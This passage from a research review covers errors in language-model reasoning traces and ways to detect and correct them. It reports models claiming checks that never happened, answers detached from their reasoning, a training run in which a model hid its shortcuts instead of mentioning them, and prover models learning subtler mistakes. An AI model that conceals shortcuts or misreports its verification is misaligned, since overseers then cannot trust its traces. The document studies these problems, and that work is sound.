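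| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,409 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 17.1 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 37.7 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9 | 11.6 | 59.5 |

On average across the six rows of results for the reasoning models QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, 79.6% of errors were not used in reaching the final answer, 6.0% were used in reaching a right answer and 14.4% were used in reaching a wrong one. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had switched to a different strategy, in ten it had corrected the step, and in three it had rejected the assumption behind it. Two errors were irrelevant facts. In the other three cases, the annotating model had missed a link, so the error may have been used.

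QwQ made about 17 errors per GPQA trace, of which about three contributed to its answer. Qwen2.5-32B, which was not trained to reason at length, made only about two errors per trace, of which 1.3 contributed to its answer. A smaller share of QwQ's errors contributed to its answer, but the number that did was higher. Someone checking a QwQ trace has to find those three errors among the 17.

The format of the question also matters. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share of errors that the model used in reaching a right answer was 3.6% on AIME and 23.3% on GPQA. AIME answers are whole numbers, while GPQA is multiple choice, so a model can reach the right option despite a mistake. The AIME row for DeepSeek-V3 needs caution because it lists 90% of errors as unused, whereas models without reasoning training have few unused errors on AIME according to the study's text.

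The finding that most errors are unused seems fairly robust. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share was almost unchanged, at 89.7%. But the share that contributed to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so that figure depends heavily on the annotator. The researchers also checked 153 of the annotated errors and found that 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were somewhat wrong and 30 were not wrong at all. The counts do not separate unsupported premises or overgeneralisations from other mistakes.

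A model's comments on its own steps give some indication of which ones to distrust. Among the three reasoning models, 78.1% of steps that drew an approving comment were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84%, so both are worth checking.

The links describe the argument in the text, which may differ from how the model computed its answer. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a measure of influence inside the model. This measure hides one step from the model's attention and records how much the probabilities of the words in later steps change. In the two models they tested, it predicted the links barely better than assuming that each step depends on the few just before it. So when the written argument uses an error to reach a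 wrong answer, the error has not been shown to cause that answer, and an error the argument never uses may still have influenced the answer.

### Answers that the trace does not produce

In other traces, the steps do not visibly lead to the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Most models counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items. In 77 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median limit, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

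They then examined 697 traces with wrong answers, using a language model to help classify them. In 434 of these (62%), the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without carrying it out. Others contradicted the answer, or described a number as correct when it had appeared before any counting began. One model's output for a set of 37 items included the claim that multiple checks had confirmed a count of 36, but the trace contained no counting.

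The 62% includes traces that ran out of tokens, so it does not mean that most of these traces were invented justifications. Dai and Fan sorted all 697 traces by their main fault and found only 104 in which the answer was detached from the reasoning. In another 247, the model had counted its own output, for example by writing a numbered list and reporting its last number. A further 151 were genuine counts with a slip, and in the remaining 195 the model never settled on an answer or never delivered it.

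Of the 151 slips, 56 were unsupported premises. The model used a correct rule, such as "the number of items is one more than the number of commas", but applied it to a number of commas it had never counted. To correct this, the model would have to count the commas, which it cannot do reliably.

Correct answers could also be unconnected to the reasoning trace. Of 80 correct answers above a model's usual limit, 30 came with no actual count. One model abandoned its tally at 93, then gave the correct answer, 198. Checking that tally for mistakes would not help a reader judge whether the answer was right.

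Some providers show only a summary of the trace, so a few of the missing counts may have been in the hidden text. Counting identical items was also chosen as a hard case for written reasoning, because a model cannot link a note to an item's place in the row. How much an answer depends on the trace varies with the task, and in another task from the same study the trace clearly did affect the answer. Gemma 4 had to track objects through a series of swaps, and the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different series. Gemma's answers tended to shift towards the substituted series when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned first, it reread the real series and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

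### Editing a faulty step

The most direct way to test whether a step matters is to change it. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) changed steps in the reasoning traces of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which translated English sentences into seven languages. One Qwen trace rendered "a chick's down" as *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (down feathers), and the mistake carried over into the Spanish translation.

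GPT-5.2 checked each trace for errors five times, ignoring any that were corrected later in the trace. An error counted if at least three of the five checks found it. By this standard, 72.8% of Qwen's traces and 80.1% of Ministral's contained at least one error.

Three bilingual annotators per language then checked the errors flagged in 30 of Qwen's traces for Urdu and 30 for Spanish.

| | Urdu | Spanish |
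|---|---|---|
| Translations with a major error | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Flagged errors that annotators confirmed | 176 of 189 (93.1%) | 29 of 58 (50.0%) |
| Accepted errors reflected in the translation | 41.1% | 84.0% |

The judge was reliable where the translations were bad, but it was pedantic about good ones. In Spanish, it flagged reasonable word choices and ambiguities that were already in the English, so correcting every Spanish flag would change many steps that were fine. The last row includes errors that annotators considered borderline.

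Bao and Carpuat tested the effect of an error by editing the trace, giving it back to the model with thinking mode off, and asking for a new translation. The mildest edits either put a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" before the faulty step or deleted the step. These edits removed less than 7% of the detected problems with Qwen (under 1% in Urdu) and 41–60% with Ministral.

The study attributes this to Qwen attending little to individual steps. Repetition may also contribute. Qwen's traces averaged 39 sentences, twice as many as Ministral's, so the same word choice may have appeared in several sentences of a trace. If so, deleting one of them would not change the decision.

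Qwen's trace had some effect on its output. When the researchers replaced the trace with one the model had written with access to a reference translation, 72–84% of the problems disappeared. This is not a useful correction method, because it requires a good translation to begin with. Deleting the faulty step and having the model rewrite everything after it removed 50–63% of Qwen's problems, but the new text introduced others, and an automatic measure of translation quality usually fell.

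A faulty step that matches a fault in the output is a good place to start looking for the cause, but the match alone does not prove that the step caused the fault. These edits also tested how a model uses a trace given in its prompt, which may differ from how it uses a trace as it writes it.

### Giving a checker's findings back to the model

Researchers can tell the model what is wrong with its trace and ask it to revise, instead of editing the trace themselves. *VeriCoT*, which translates steps into logic and searches for missing premises, did this with traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a trace failed, the system gave the model the formulas, the premises and the reason for each failure, then checked the model's new version. The table gives percentages of all traces, for the variant in which a language model also judged the premises.

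| Questions | Passed, before and after | Correct answer, before and after | Passed with a wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.6 | 75.8 → 73.7 | 2.7 → 5.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 → 36.9 | 81.4 → 80.5 | 4.0 → 6.0 |
| SARA | 15.2 → 23.0 | 80.0 → 81.0 | 2.0 → 3.3 |

The study reports that the share of traces that passed rose by an average of 12.3 points. That figure uses the better of two variants for each set of questions, and the average rise for the variant in the table was 11.6 points. Answer accuracy barely changed, and it fell in two of the three sets.

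Much of the feedback therefore seems to have changed the model's argument but not its answer. That can still be useful, since stated premises are easier to check. But the last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that more wrong answers came with a trace that the checker accepted after feedback. A pass still suggested that the answer was correct, though slightly less strongly than before on ProofWriter. No human annotators compared the original and revised traces, so it is unclear how many of the new passes reflect sounder reasoning rather than wording that suits the solver.

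*VeriCoT* also used the checks to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One version was trained on randomly chosen traces by Claude, and another only on traces that had passed the checks. A later stage used pairs of traces for the same question, one that passed and one that failed, to train the model to prefer the one that passed.

| Training | BioASQ: passed | BioASQ: correct | ProofWriter: passed | ProofWriter: correct |
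|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 77.4 | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| Random traces | 22.9 | 78.5 | 24.6 | 47.3 |
| Traces that passed | 22.9 | 79.7 | 23.2 | 51.1 |
| Traces that passed, then pairs | 26.8 | 79.4 | 27.8 | 51.8 |

Training on traces that had passed improved the model's answers, but its own traces were no more likely to pass than after training on random traces. The study attributes the better answers to the filter, which selects traces that are more often correct. Training on pairs raised the pass rate by about four points in each set but hardly changed accuracy.

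A simpler method is to have models review and revise their own solutions, which Sheng and colleagues tried on 40 of the IneqMath problems. After one round, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions that passed all five judges rose from 43% to 48%. That is only two more solutions, which could easily be chance.

### Rewarding steps that agree with other attempts

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent errors through training, building on their finding that small models often misstate facts they get right in isolation. If a model usually knows the derivative of x³ − 3x, most of its attempts at a problem should state it correctly, and a step that gives the wrong derivative will conflict with them. Comparing attempts could therefore expose the error without an outside source.

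They start from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and each attempt receives credit or blame according to how its reward compares with the average of the eight. Every step in an attempt receives the same credit or blame, so a false step in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the rest.

The new method adjusts this step by step:

1. The model being trained compares each step with each of the other seven attempts. It gives +1 if the other attempt supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither.
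2. These values are added up, with a weight of 0.8 for attempts that earned a positive reward and 0.2 for the others. If four successful attempts support a step and three unsuccessful ones contradict it, the step scores 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.6.
3. The score changes the step's share of the credit or blame. In a successful attempt the multiplier is 1 + 0.05z, and in an unsuccessful one it is 1 − 0.05z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's score exceeds the average for that attempt. The multiplier always stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

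A step two standard deviations above the average therefore gets 10% more credit in a successful attempt and 10% less blame in an unsuccessful one.

The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, four in mathematics and three that test for false statements. The second-best method, SEED-GRPO, adjusts the credit for whole attempts based on how uncertain the model is.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SEED-GRPO | With the step reward |
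|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.85 | 43.77 | 45.46 | 47.26 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.75 | 64.27 | 64.98 | 65.99 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.00 | 43.25 | 44.01 | 45.51 |

Training with the step reward scored 1.7 to 3.5 points higher overall than ordinary GRPO and 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than the runner-up. Each training step took over 40% longer. Some of the benchmarks are small, so results on a single benchmark can be misleading. The largest gain over the runner-up, on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B-Base, was two problems out of 30.

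Hu and colleagues also repeated their diagnosis of errors on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Errors on facts that the model got right in isolation, which the method targets, fell from 22.8% of problems to 16.9%, while contradictions rose from 7.1% to 7.7%. However, the comparison is with the model before any training. Ordinary GRPO also improves accuracy, and the study does not report how much it alone would have reduced these errors.

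The reward relies on the imperfect judgement of the model being trained. About a quarter of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reported were mistaken, judged by GPT-4.1's labels. A more basic limitation is that the reward measures whether attempts agree, not whether their premises are supported, so the method suits occasional errors better than consistent ones. If a model assumes in all eight attempts that the servers share a database, the attempts will agree and the assumption will score well. The same applies to a false premise from a familiar puzzle, or to a general claim that the model always accepts after a few cases.

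### Changing what is written more than what is done

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the text of the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the traces would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

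Rewarding well-supported steps could have a similar effect, although this is an inference from Google's case and none of the correction studies tested it. The two situations differ, because Google's penalty discouraged an admission, whereas a reward for support would encourage the model to give reasons. But a model could avoid a low score for "all the servers share one database" in several ways. It could look for evidence or drop the claim, as intended. It could also add a phrase that only sounds like a reason, or keep assuming a shared database without writing it down, which would make the unsupported premise harder to notice.

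After training on pairs, the traces passed more often but the answers stayed much the same. This fits the concern, but the model may just have learned to explain the same answers better, which would be harmless. The step-consistency reward seems less risky because it changes the credit for a step by at most a fifth, whether that credit is positive still depends on the reward for the attempt, and the answers did improve. The risk is probably greatest when a convincing text can earn the whole reward. In the prover-verifier experiments, a model rewarded for making wrong solutions convincing learned to make subtler mistakes.

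Training a model to support its steps better helps readers who want a sound argument for an answer, even if the model reached the answer another way. But developers could lose evidence of what the model relied on. Researchers could measure that loss by changing a relevant fact in the prompt, such as whether two servers share a database, and counting how often the answer changes without the trace mentioning that fact. If this happened more often after training, the model would have learned to leave out premises that it still used.
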